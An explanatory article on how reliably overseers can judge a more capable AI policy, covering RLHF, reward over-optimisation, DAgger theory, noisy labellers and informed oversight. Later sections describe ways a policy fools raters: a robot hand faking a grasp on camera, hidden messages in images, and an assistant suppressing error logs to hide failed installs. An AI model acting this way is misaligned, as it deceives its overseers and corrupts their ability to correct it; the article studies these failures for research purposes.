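# How reliably overseers can judge the outputs of a policy more capable than they are

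## What overseers are asked to judge, and how they can fail

Developers train many AI systems on judgements of their outputs. The system produces an answer, a computer program or a series of actions, someone judges it, and training makes outputs like the approved ones more common. When people supply the judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, meaning a rule that turns a situation or prompt into an action or output. The overseer is whoever judges those outputs, whether a person, a second model, or the two together. A rater is a person who judges single outputs, usually for pay and within a time limit.

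The method relies on people's ability to recognise good work that they could not produce. Someone who doesn't know how to make a simulated robot do a backflip can still tell a clean backflip from a fall. That advantage shrinks as the policy improves. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher described a point beyond which people can no longer adequately supervise what the model generates. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep judgement accurate past that point. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) frames the problem more broadly, to include supervision that is merely scarce or limited.

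### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the loop in its present form. Its policies moved simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better one. Such training can need thousands of hours of play, which is too much for people to watch, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the contractors' choices and used its predictions to score the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions.

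Language models go through much the same process. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three repeated stages: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. Split a little more finely, the loop runs like this:

1. The policy produces outputs, for example two answers to the same prompt.
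2. Raters compare the answers, or grade them one at a time.
3. The developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' judgements.
4. The developer trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.
5. The new policy produces outputs, and these go back to the raters.

Comparisons are more common than grades in step 2, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. However, Lambert points out that the winning answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

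The reward model in step 3 is trained on these choices to give each output a score R. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers output A to output B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))). If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either output. If A scores one point higher, the rater picks it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

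The method can tolerate some rater error. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons, but the reward model learns errors that most raters make in the same direction.

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists AI evaluators and executable tests alongside human preferences as sources of feedback. AI evaluators are used partly because they are cheaper than people. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of an AI judgement at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. By the reasoning above, bias is the worse fault, since more data does not remove it. Automatic tests have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues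 note that a test that runs perfectly can still accept a bad solution if it leaves out the relevant cases.

### Why raters need fresh outputs

Step 5 takes time and money, but Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy learns. When they skipped this step and collected one large set of judgements at the start, a policy trained to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly.

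On-policy data comes from the current policy's own behaviour. Lambert notes that people use the term loosely for preference data, to mean outputs from the current family of models, not just the latest version. Some looseness is unavoidable, because human judgements tend to arrive in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, and the policy may change between batches.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a reward model trained on old data becomes unreliable. A reward model cannot reproduce human preferences exactly everywhere, so training finds the best approximation for the outputs in the data, which came from the starting policy. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation is generally best for its new outputs. Even unlimited data from the starting policy would not fix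 this. The reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls.

Their own remedy retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, without new labels, and gives more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. The weighting makes the estimate less stable, and the guarantee weakens as the largest weights grow, so the method suits moderate changes in the policy better than large ones.

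The more direct remedy is to ask the raters for new comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic collected comparisons using its best current policy, mixed them with the existing data, and retrained the reward model and then the policy. It expected the newer policy to produce more high-scoring answers, the range where the reward model most needed comparisons to learn from. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the options for each round: train on the latest comparisons alone, on all of them so far, or on a sample. The idea of asking a teacher about situations the learner itself encounters is older than RLHF, and a well-known example is DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm.

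These methods repair the reward model only if the raters judge the new outputs correctly. If they cannot, training on fresh data makes the reward model reproduce their mistakes more closely.

### Three reasons for a wrong judgement

To count an overseer's mistakes, a researcher needs a gold label, which is an answer more trustworthy than the overseer's. It may come from an answer key or an expert with enough time. A false positive is a wrong output that the overseer accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that the overseer rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts. In training, a false negative withholds reward from good behaviour, while a false positive rewards bad behaviour and makes it more common.

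Some experiments take their gold labels from a large reward model, called the gold model, instead of from people. The set-up goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough gauge of its size) and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to imitate its preferences. Such experiments are cheap and exact. But because the gold model is right by definition, they can measure how badly a reward model copies its overseer but not how often a human overseer would have been wrong.

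An overseer can misjudge an output because that kind of output is unfamiliar. The reward model in the previous section is the clearest example. Human raters can make the same mistake, because they work from long written instructions full of corner cases, and instructions written for one model may not cover what its successor does. Practice on the new outputs, with corrections, should reduce these mistakes.

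Other outputs are hard to check even when they look familiar, because the overseer may lack time, information, knowledge or ability. Raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which rewards haste, and sometimes they cannot see everything that matters. Casper and colleagues class both problems as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could reasonably address them. They class the problem as fundamental when a person has full information and plenty of time but still judges badly because the task is too hard. They call the line between the two classes soft. In practice it depends partly on budget, since a check that a rater cannot do in five minutes may be routine for a specialist with a week.

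Selection is a separate source of error, because training reinforces outputs that score well, whether they are good or the judge has overrated them. Suppose a rater accepts 5 of every 100 wrong answers. If training teaches the policy to repeat only answers like those that passed, the rater will accept most of the wrong answers that remain, even though the rater is as careful as before. This can happen without the policy intending it. Lambert calls the result over-optimisation. As training pushes the policy towards a higher score, true quality first improves and then gets worse. Aouad and colleagues show that how far a developer can safely push depends in part on how many comparisons the reward model learned from.

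The reasons overseers fail often act together. Casper and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which on screen looked like reaching towards it. The raters could not judge depth from the images, and training selected the movement that exploited this.

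The reasons are still worth separating because their remedies differ. Fresh examples help when outputs are unfamiliar. More time, better information or a capable assistant helps when outputs are hard to check. These remedies may not help against selection, where the usual defences are to limit how hard the policy is trained against any one judge, or to check its outputs with a judge not used in training.

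### What "reliable" can mean

An overseer may be reliable in the sense of being accurate on average, meaning that most of its judgements on some collection of outputs match the gold labels. This is the easiest property to measure, but it depends heavily on the collection. It can also hide over-reliance on an AI assistant that is usually right. The speaker in *Scalable Oversight* described how raters with an assistant might score better overall than unassisted raters, yet do worse on the cases where the assistant is wrong.

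Accuracy under training pressure is a stricter requirement. The overseer must correctly judge the outputs of a policy trained against it, and that training favours outputs the overseer rates highly, whether or not the ratings are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested this by comparing an AI judge's rewards with the answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small language model produced in each training run, rather than on a fixed benchmark. This test only works for questions with an answer key, which excludes most of the work that overseers struggle to judge.

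Finally, an overseer can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. About 80% of the judgements it makes with 80% confidence should turn out right. A rater who is wrong three times in ten but can say which cases are doubtful may be more useful than one who is wrong once in ten and equally sure of everything, because the developer can send the doubtful cases to someone better placed to judge them. Zhang and colleagues similarly divide the work on AI judges into correcting systematic bias in scores, managing uncertainty, and staying robust as the policy changes.

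### An illustration: approval rises and correctness falls

In an invented example, a rater accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones from a policy that is right 60% of the time. After training, the policy is right 70% of the time. The rater still accepts 90% of its correct outputs, but now accepts 65% of its wrong ones.

| Out of 100 outputs | First policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
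| Correct | 60 | 70 |
| Correct and approved | 54 | 63 |
| Wrong and approved | 12 | 19.5 |
| All approved | 66 | 82.5 |
| Correct share of those approved | 82% | 76% |

An approved output is now less likely to be correct than before, even though the policy has improved and the approval rate has gone up. With these figures, this happens whenever the false positive rate is above about 47%.

A drop in obvious mistakes can explain at most part of the rise in the false positive rate. If the better policy had only stopped making obvious mistakes, the rate would rise even if the rater judged every output exactly as before, but the number of wrong outputs that pass would not. That number grew from 12 to 19.5 in every hundred outputs. If the prompts and the rater's standards are the same, the new policy must be making mistakes that pass on some prompts where the old policy made mistakes that failed,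 or made none.

A developer cannot detect this from the approval rate alone. A developer who assumed that the rater's error rates had not changed would infer from an 82.5% approval rate that the policy is right 87.5% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. To find the error, the developer would have to check a sample of approved outputs against gold labels, which are hardest to obtain for work that the raters could not have done themselves.

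## Learning theory: what interactive training assumes about the labeller

Labelling the current policy's actions is easiest to analyse in imitation learning, where a policy learns to act as an expert would and never sees a score for its actions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that training a language model to predict the next word can be viewed as imitation learning. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is the best-known interactive method for imitation learning, and the theory around it describes what fresh labels achieve and what they require of the labeller.

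### How DAgger works

In behaviour cloning, the simplest way to imitate an expert, researchers record the expert at work and train a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation, or state. The recordings contain only states that the expert reached, so one mistake can take the policy to a state where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make more mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger as a remedy:

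1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels every state the policy visited with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

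Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track, with a human expert steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled moments each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and the recordings did not show what to do right next to one.

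The guarantees for the two methods use these symbols:

- T is the number of steps in the task.
- J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over those steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1.
- π* is the expert's policy.
- ε is the error rate, meaning how often the learned policy picks a different action from the expert.
- u is the most that one departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

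Behaviour cloning guarantees J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, where ε is the error rate in states that the expert visits. After enough rounds, DAgger guarantees J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, plus a constant, where ε is instead the error rate in states that the learned policies visit.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the behaviour cloning bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is the highest cost possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. The DAgger bound allows u × 100 × 0.01 = u. If the expert can undo any mistake by losing one step, the policy loses about one step. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u is close to 100 and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

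The quadratic bound describes a worst case, but errors can also compound badly in practice. Ross and colleagues cite the example of a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With the same figures, it would make one mistake in 100 steps if every input were correct. When it uses its own predictions as inputs, a formula they give puts the expected number of mistakes at about 29.

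### What the guarantee leaves out

In the proof, the label for a state s is π*(s), the action that the expert's policy takes there, so no label can count as wrong. If the expert chooses a bad action in some state, DAgger trains the policy to copy it, and the bound still holds because it compares the policy with the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states that the expert can be any policy and need not be optimal.

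DAgger obtains labels for the states where the policy needs them, but it assumes that the expert knows what to do there. That assumption was reasonable in the Mario experiment, where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It is less reasonable for people, who may act well in states they reach themselves but poorly in states that a very different policy reaches. Laskey and colleagues later studied this difficulty with people teaching a robot.

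### What wrong labels cost

The following estimates are simple derivations from the DAgger bound and from standard probability.

Suppose the expert consistently gives the wrong label in a share η of the states that the policy visits, and the policy departs from the expert's labels in a share ε of them. The policy can then be wrong in up to ε + η of those states, and its loss can exceed that of a policy that always acts correctly by up to about uT(ε + η). More data or a larger network may reduce ε, but neither changes η. With T = 100, u = 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the extra loss can reach about 6, compared with 1 if the expert's labels were all correct. Even a policy that matched every label could have an extra loss of 5.

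The rate η also depends on which states the policy visits. For example, if an expert mislabels 1% of familiar states and 20% of unfamiliar ones, η is 2.9% when 10% of the policy's states are unfamiliar. If a later policy spends half its time in unfamiliar states, η rises to 10.5%, even though the expert's skill hasn't changed.

Random errors, by contrast, average out. Suppose a labeller chooses between two labels and picks the right one with probability p, independently each time. The margin m is the gap between the two probabilities, p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. After n labels, the right answer leads by nm votes on average, while chance moves the lead by about √n. To distinguish the lead from chance, nm must be well above √n, which takes a number of labels proportional to 1/m².

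| Chance that one label is right | Margin | Labels that guarantee a 95% chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 10 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 24 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 600 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 15,000 |
| 45% | −0.1 | No number is enough |

The figures come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard and somewhat cautious bound. A labeller who splits 55/45 must be asked 25 times as often as one who splits 75/25, because the margin over 50% is five times smaller. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) cites a proof that any method needs a number of labels of this order to tell a case just above 50% from one just below it.

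The same arithmetic applies to comparisons in RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75/25 split in preferences corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points between the scores of two outputs, and a 55/45 split corresponds to a gap of 0.2. If a better policy produces pairs of outputs that raters find harder to tell apart, each comparison provides much less information.

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. If the labeller is wrong more often than right on some case, adding labels makes the majority vote less accurate, even as it looks more decisive. When the labeller is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 labels is correct about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than once in a thousand.

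### Learning from a noisy expert

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) adds random expert error to the theory. In each state, the expert's answer is drawn at random from a probability distribution over the possible actions. The margin in a state is the probability of the most likely action minus that of the second most likely. The learner's target is the ideal policy, which always takes the action the expert is most likely to suggest.

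This definition removes noise from the target but leaves systematic error in it. If the expert suggests the wrong action 55% of the time, that action becomes part of the ideal policy. Sekhari and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal policy reflects the expert's model and may not be the best one for the task.

The first result uses a constructed task in which the expert's margin is above 1/4 at every step. Any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations still needs on the order of 2^T of them, which is about a million for 20 steps. A simple calculation suggests why. An expert who picks the best action 75% of the time at each step will complete 20 steps without a mistake about once in 315 attempts, and 50 steps less than once in a million. The recordings therefore contain almost nothing about the later part of the ideal path. A learner that can ask the expert questions avoids this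 problem. It can ask repeatedly to identify the best first action, take that action, and then ask about the next state.

At each state, their algorithm measures the disagreement among all models of the expert that fit the labels so far. It requests a new label only if its estimate of the margin is small enough for that disagreement to change the preferred action. The number of labels it requests grows with 1/m², as in the table above, and with a measure of how complicated the expert's behaviour might be.

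More surprisingly, the guarantee from Sekhari and colleagues depends only on how often the ideal policy, rather than the learner, would enter states with small margins. The usual analysis of DAgger adds up errors over the states the learner visits. Since the learner might visit any state, the expert would need a clear opinion in all of them, which Sekhari and colleagues consider too much to ask. A human driver may know exactly what to do in ordinary traffic but hesitate in an emergency they have rarely faced.

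A learner that starts in the same state as the ideal policy stays on the ideal path until its first wrong action, so its first departure must happen in a state on that path. If the expert has a clear opinion in such states, the learner soon stops departing, and the expert's confusion elsewhere matters little. The drawback is that the analysis counts each departure as if it could ruin the rest of the run, whereas DAgger's bound is tighter when the expert can recover.

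This is reassuring for a learner that starts out worse than its teacher, since the unfamiliar states it reaches are mostly the results of mistakes. It is less reassuring when the policy is more capable than the labeller, because unfamiliar states may then lie on the best path, and the labeller's margins in those states may be small or favour the wrong action.

Sekhari and colleagues also study two variations that resemble oversight more closely. In the first, analysed only for single decisions, the learner proposes an action and is told only whether it matches the expert's. This feedback carries less information, and their bound on mistakes is worse. Letting the learner ask about two actions per case removes much of this disadvantage. In the second, several experts each know part of the task, such as driving on motorways, in cities or off-road. One way to combine them is to count only the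 votes of experts whose margin in the current state exceeds a threshold. The learner can then do better than any single expert, provided the confident experts are right.

### Asking where the model is unsure

Active learning studies how to choose which cases to label, and is called selective sampling when the cases arrive one at a time. The usual rule is to request labels where the model is unsure. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) applies a version of this rule to DAgger. The learner requests a label with probability b/(b + z), where z is the gap between the model's scores for its two best actions and b controls how often it requests labels. It always requests a label when the gap is zero, and does so half the time when the gap equals b.

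The rule saves labels when the model is unsure for lack of data. But a model can also be unsure because a case is close to the boundary between two answers, and the labeller is likely to be unsure there too. Zhu and Nowak call learners that follow uncertainty "noise-seeking". They prove that for any sufficiently large number of labels, there are problems on which such a learner wastes labels on cases where two answers are almost equally likely and neglects cases where a mistake would matter more. In an early experiment by Lang and Baum, a network that chose its own queries ended up asking about images of digits that people could not reliably label.

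Zhu and Nowak's remedy is to let the trained model decline to answer. Declining counts as slightly better than guessing, for example as an error of 0.49 instead of 0.5. For each case, the learner keeps a range of plausible values for the probability that the right label is "yes". If the whole range lies close to one half, the learner abstains and requests no more labels for that case. It requests a label only if the range includes one half but also extends well beyond it. The number of labels needed then grows very slowly as the accuracy target tightens. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents the same result and stresses that the learner abstains only on cases where the true probability is close to one half.

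The labeller may also be allowed to abstain. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies a labeller who can answer yes, no or "don't know", and who abstains more often close to the decision boundary. Its algorithm can locate the boundary from the abstentions alone. It asks repeatedly at three points, compares how often the labeller abstains at each, and moves towards the point with more abstentions.

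Using abstentions can greatly reduce the number of questions the algorithm needs. Suppose the labeller's chance of answering and advantage over guessing both grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an earlier method needed about 1/ε³ questions to locate the boundary to within ε, while this one needs about 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is a million questions against a hundred. A rating form that forces a choice may therefore throw away useful information. The reduction disappears, however, if the labeller abstains at a constant rate around the boundary, because the algorithm then has to rely on the noisy answers. Abstentions could also mislead the algorithm if raters skipped cases because they were tired or hurried. Yan and colleagues also assume that when the labeller answers, the answer is wrong at most half the time.

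A learner can also use uncertainty to decide whom to ask. Brantley and colleagues give the learner a cheap source of labels, such as a dictionary or a set of rules, alongside an expensive expert. A second model predicts when the two sources will disagree, and the learner consults the expert only then. But this second model gets feedback on only some of its mistakes. The expert's answer corrects it when it wrongly predicts disagreement, but when it wrongly predicts agreement, the learner doesn't consult the expert and the cheap label's error goes into the training data.

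They solve this by consulting the expert on some of the cases where the model predicts agreement. In the underlying method, the probability of consulting the expert on such a case is √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of cases checked so far and m is here the number of mistakes found. After 3 mistakes in 100 checks, the probability is 20%. On three text-labelling tasks with simulated experts, their method needed significantly fewer expert labels for comparable or better accuracy. Rechecking a sample of the outputs raters approved serves the same purpose.

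### Labellers who work out the answer later

The theory so far treats the labeller's ability as fixed. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) allows it to improve. In the paper's example, a person sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball cannot at first decide how to label a page selling basketball jerseys. After seeing several similar pages, the person settles on a rule and applies it to all such pages from then on.

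In the model, the labeller knows how to label some regions of the data and initially answers "don't know" in K others. Each new question about an unknown region has a probability β of producing an epiphany, after which the labeller can label the whole region. An epiphany takes 1/β questions on average, so K regions add roughly K/β questions. With ten regions and a 5% chance per question, that is about 200. The learner may avoid some of these questions if the unknown regions have little effect on which model is best.

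This fairly describes outputs that are unfamiliar, where practice helps, but not outputs that are too hard to check. If the labeller could never work out the answer, β would be zero and the wait would never end. The model also assumes that after an epiphany the labeller understands the region permanently. A labeller who confidently settles on the wrong rule would instead add to the systematic error η.

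### When interaction helps at all

DAgger's advantage over training on recordings may be smaller than the T²ε bound suggests. Foster and colleagues re-examined behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability and is already used to train language models. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in a given state and that the learner's network can represent the expert's policy. With n demonstrations and a total reward of at most R, the shortfall is then at most about 8R × log(2N/δ)/n, where N is the number of policies under consideration and δ is the accepted chance of failure. This bound does not depend separately on the number of steps. They also prove that no interactive method can improve on this bound for every set of policies.

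Their proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The policy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. Recordings of the expert therefore do test the policy where it would make its first mistake. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the shortfall.

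This seems to conflict with the finding that a noisy expert can require exponentially many demonstrations, but the two results set different goals for the learner. Foster and colleagues allow experts who act randomly, and their learner only has to perform as well as the expert, mistakes included. Sekhari and colleagues require the learner to match the expert's most likely choice at every step. Recordings may be enough to match a labeller's performance, but learning what the labeller would say on reflection may require asking them questions.

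Interaction can still help when the expert's behaviour is too complicated for the learner to copy. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first move is very hard to learn and the second is easy. A learner that only has recordings of the expert must master the first move, but one that can ask the expert questions can get it wrong and learn how to correct the mistake at the second step. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but later work generalizes the idea.

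*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an interactive learner needs to represent only the expert's value function, which is the expected total reward after each action if the expert then takes over. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy, for instance when the expert chooses in a complicated way between equally good actions. The paper also proves that learning from recordings alone cannot exploit this simplicity without further assumptions. In their experiments, the researchers' algorithm outperformed both DAgger and behaviour cloning, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

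*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) provides similar evidence from a comparison of experts. DAgger brought meaningful gains over learning from recordings mainly when the expert had full information, including how future events would turn out. With experts that lacked this knowledge, the gains were marginal. Interaction was most useful when the labeller knew much more than the policy, which is the reverse of the situation in scalable oversight.

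### From copying to judging

In imitation learning, a label is the action the expert would take. At best, these guarantees ensure a policy as good as the expert, or as good as the expert's most likely choices. Any improvement beyond that would come from luck or from information outside the labels.

Judging outputs has no such cap, because the overseer only needs to recognise the right answer, not produce it. The limit is how well the overseer can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a policy solves 20% of a set of problems, and an overseer who could solve none of them accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted answers are correct, so training on them can take the policy well beyond what the overseer could do alone. If the overseer accepts 30% of the wrong answers, the figure drops to 43%. If it accepts 90% of them, the figure is 20%, the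 same as without the overseer.

A labeller may need evidence beyond the output itself to judge it. In an example from *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to wash a cup. Even if it carries out every movement successfully, someone still has to check whether the cup is clean.

Training on approval rewards the policy for wrong outputs that the overseer accepts. DAgger, which trains the policy to copy an expert, may lead it into states where the expert gives bad advice, but does not reward it for going there. Training on approval can therefore raise the error rate η, and a bound that treats η as fixed will then underestimate the damage.

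## Theories of an overseer who knows less than the policy

The bounds for interactive learning take the labeller's error rate as given. AI safety researchers have tried to explain where the errors come from when the policy knows something its overseer does not.

### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper that popularised RLHF, described this situation in 2016 as the informed oversight problem. In his example, the overseer rewards an agent for original art. If the agent copies a picture that the overseer has never seen, the copy looks original and earns the same reward as original work. To detect copying, the overseer needs to know which existing pictures the agent used, and the agent's picture may not reveal that.

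An overseer's judgments are not guaranteed to be reliable even if it is more intelligent than the policy. The wiki entry *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) considers an overseer B that gives an output y the reward B(y) and wants the policy to maximise the true value U(y). The rewards work as intended if the policy cannot predict where B(y) differs from U(y), but a policy that can predict these errors gets more reward by seeking them out. Even a policy weaker than the overseer may be able to do this, because while choosing y it considered particular facts and arguments that the overseer may never have thought of.

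Suppose a Sudoku-like puzzle has many solutions, and the policy finds one but submits only some of its digits. A smarter overseer can also find solutions, but most will not match those digits, so the overseer cannot tell from them whether the digits belong to a full solution. In another of jessicat's examples, the overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but cannot detect such messages.

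A comment on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* notes that a policy with a good partial Sudoku can prove it is good by showing the remaining digits, and has an incentive to do so. The cat pictures differ because only a bad output has a short proof. That proof is the hidden message, which a policy optimized for approval has no incentive to reveal.

The overseer could inspect the policy's reasoning, but would then have to understand how the policy works internally. Christiano also raised the possibility of paying for explanations, by adding a bonus to the reward for how much an explanation tells the overseer about the action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objected that this leads the policy either to withhold damaging explanations or to choose actions because they are easy to explain. The following invented rewards show both effects:

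| Action | No bonus | Bonus of 5 | Bonus of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint an original, with nothing to disclose | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Copy a picture and hide it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Copy a picture and explain how | 2 | 7 | 11 |

With a small bonus for confessing, the best choice is still to copy and hide it, while a large bonus makes it worthwhile to copy and confess. Producing original work is not the best choice at any bonus size.

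Saunders proposed an overseer that remembers earlier explanations. It uses them to score each action before reading the new explanation, then gives a bonus only for new information. A policy that copies and explains the copying does well once. The next time, the overseer recognises the trick, so the same copy scores 2 with no bonus and the original scores higher. This requires explanations that help the overseer recognise similar cases. Saunders also acknowledged a dangerous interval in which the policy can already carry out a deception but cannot yet explain it well enough for the overseer to understand.

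In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders instead considered raising the penalty for concealment as detection becomes less likely. If hiding something gains one point and the overseer catches it one time in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 100 points. The overseer therefore needs a good estimate of how often it fails to notice concealment, and the policy has to respond to a penalty it almost never receives.

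### When the rater sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of RLHF in which the rater has incomplete information. The rater sees some evidence of what the policy did, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the output with the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns how good outputs look to the rater and trains the policy to maximise that.

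In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can hide a failure by suppressing error messages, and the rater would score a hidden failure lower still, here by 1 more point. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried to install CUDA.

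- With normal logging, success is worth 11 and failure −4, an average of 3.5. The rater sees both outcomes correctly.
- With errors suppressed, success is worth 11 and failure −5, an average of 3.0.
- To the rater, however, the suppressed failure looks worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. The average value therefore appears to be 5.4.

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to estimate the chance of a hidden failure at more than 5/6, or about 83%.

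Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as a policy looking better to the rater than the truly best policy, and making the rater overestimate its results by more than the best policy does. They also define overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

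Suspicious raters can cause overjustification. If installing CUDA works only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But the log will then contain no message about CUDA, and a rater who is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and leaving any errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, so RLHF selects the attempt.

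The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence. If RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and would not have selected the optimal one, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The model also assumes that the rater reasons without error, though the rater's belief may be mistaken. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic.

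A developer who knew what the rater believed could try to correct for those beliefs. In three of four small tests with a simulated rater, this correction led to the best policy, which standard RLHF never found. The correction cannot recover information that the feedback doesn't contain. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater's comparisons reveal only the average value the rater places on the two outcomes, even if one is terrible and the other excellent.

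Nobody forms explicit beliefs about every event in a long computer session. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", each with a strength. The apparent value of an output is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values the feature. If a developer knows that a rater mistook a hovering robot hand for a grasping one, the developer can still learn from the rater's approval that the rater values grasping.

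This works fully only if the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that could occur. For example, a rater who assumes that all tidy programs are correct reveals only how much tidiness and correctness are worth together. Developers also lack a list of the features people use. Lang and Forré suggest finding them in the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical, and they leave this to future experiments.

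### How selection magnifies errors

An unbiased judge will still overrate the outputs it scores highest. Suppose each output's score is its true value plus an independent error that averages zero, and that the true values and errors are normally distributed with variances σv² and σe², respectively.

The variance of the scores is then σv² + σe², where σv² is the variance of true value and σe² is the variance of the error. If an output scores x points above average, its expected true value is x × σv²/(σv² + σe²) points above average. Error makes up the remaining σe²/(σv² + σe²) of the apparent gain, which is one half when the variances are equal and three quarters when the error variance is three times the variance of true value.

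The table shows the average result of picking the highest-scoring of 100 outputs when σv² is 1:

| Error variance | Apparent gain | True gain | Error's share of the apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 9 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 90% |

The least accurate judge reports the largest gain. The problem can also grow as the policy improves, even with the same judge. If the policy's outputs become more alike in quality, so that the standard deviation of their true values halves while the judge's errors stay the same size, error's share of the variance in the judge's scores rises from 50% to 80%.

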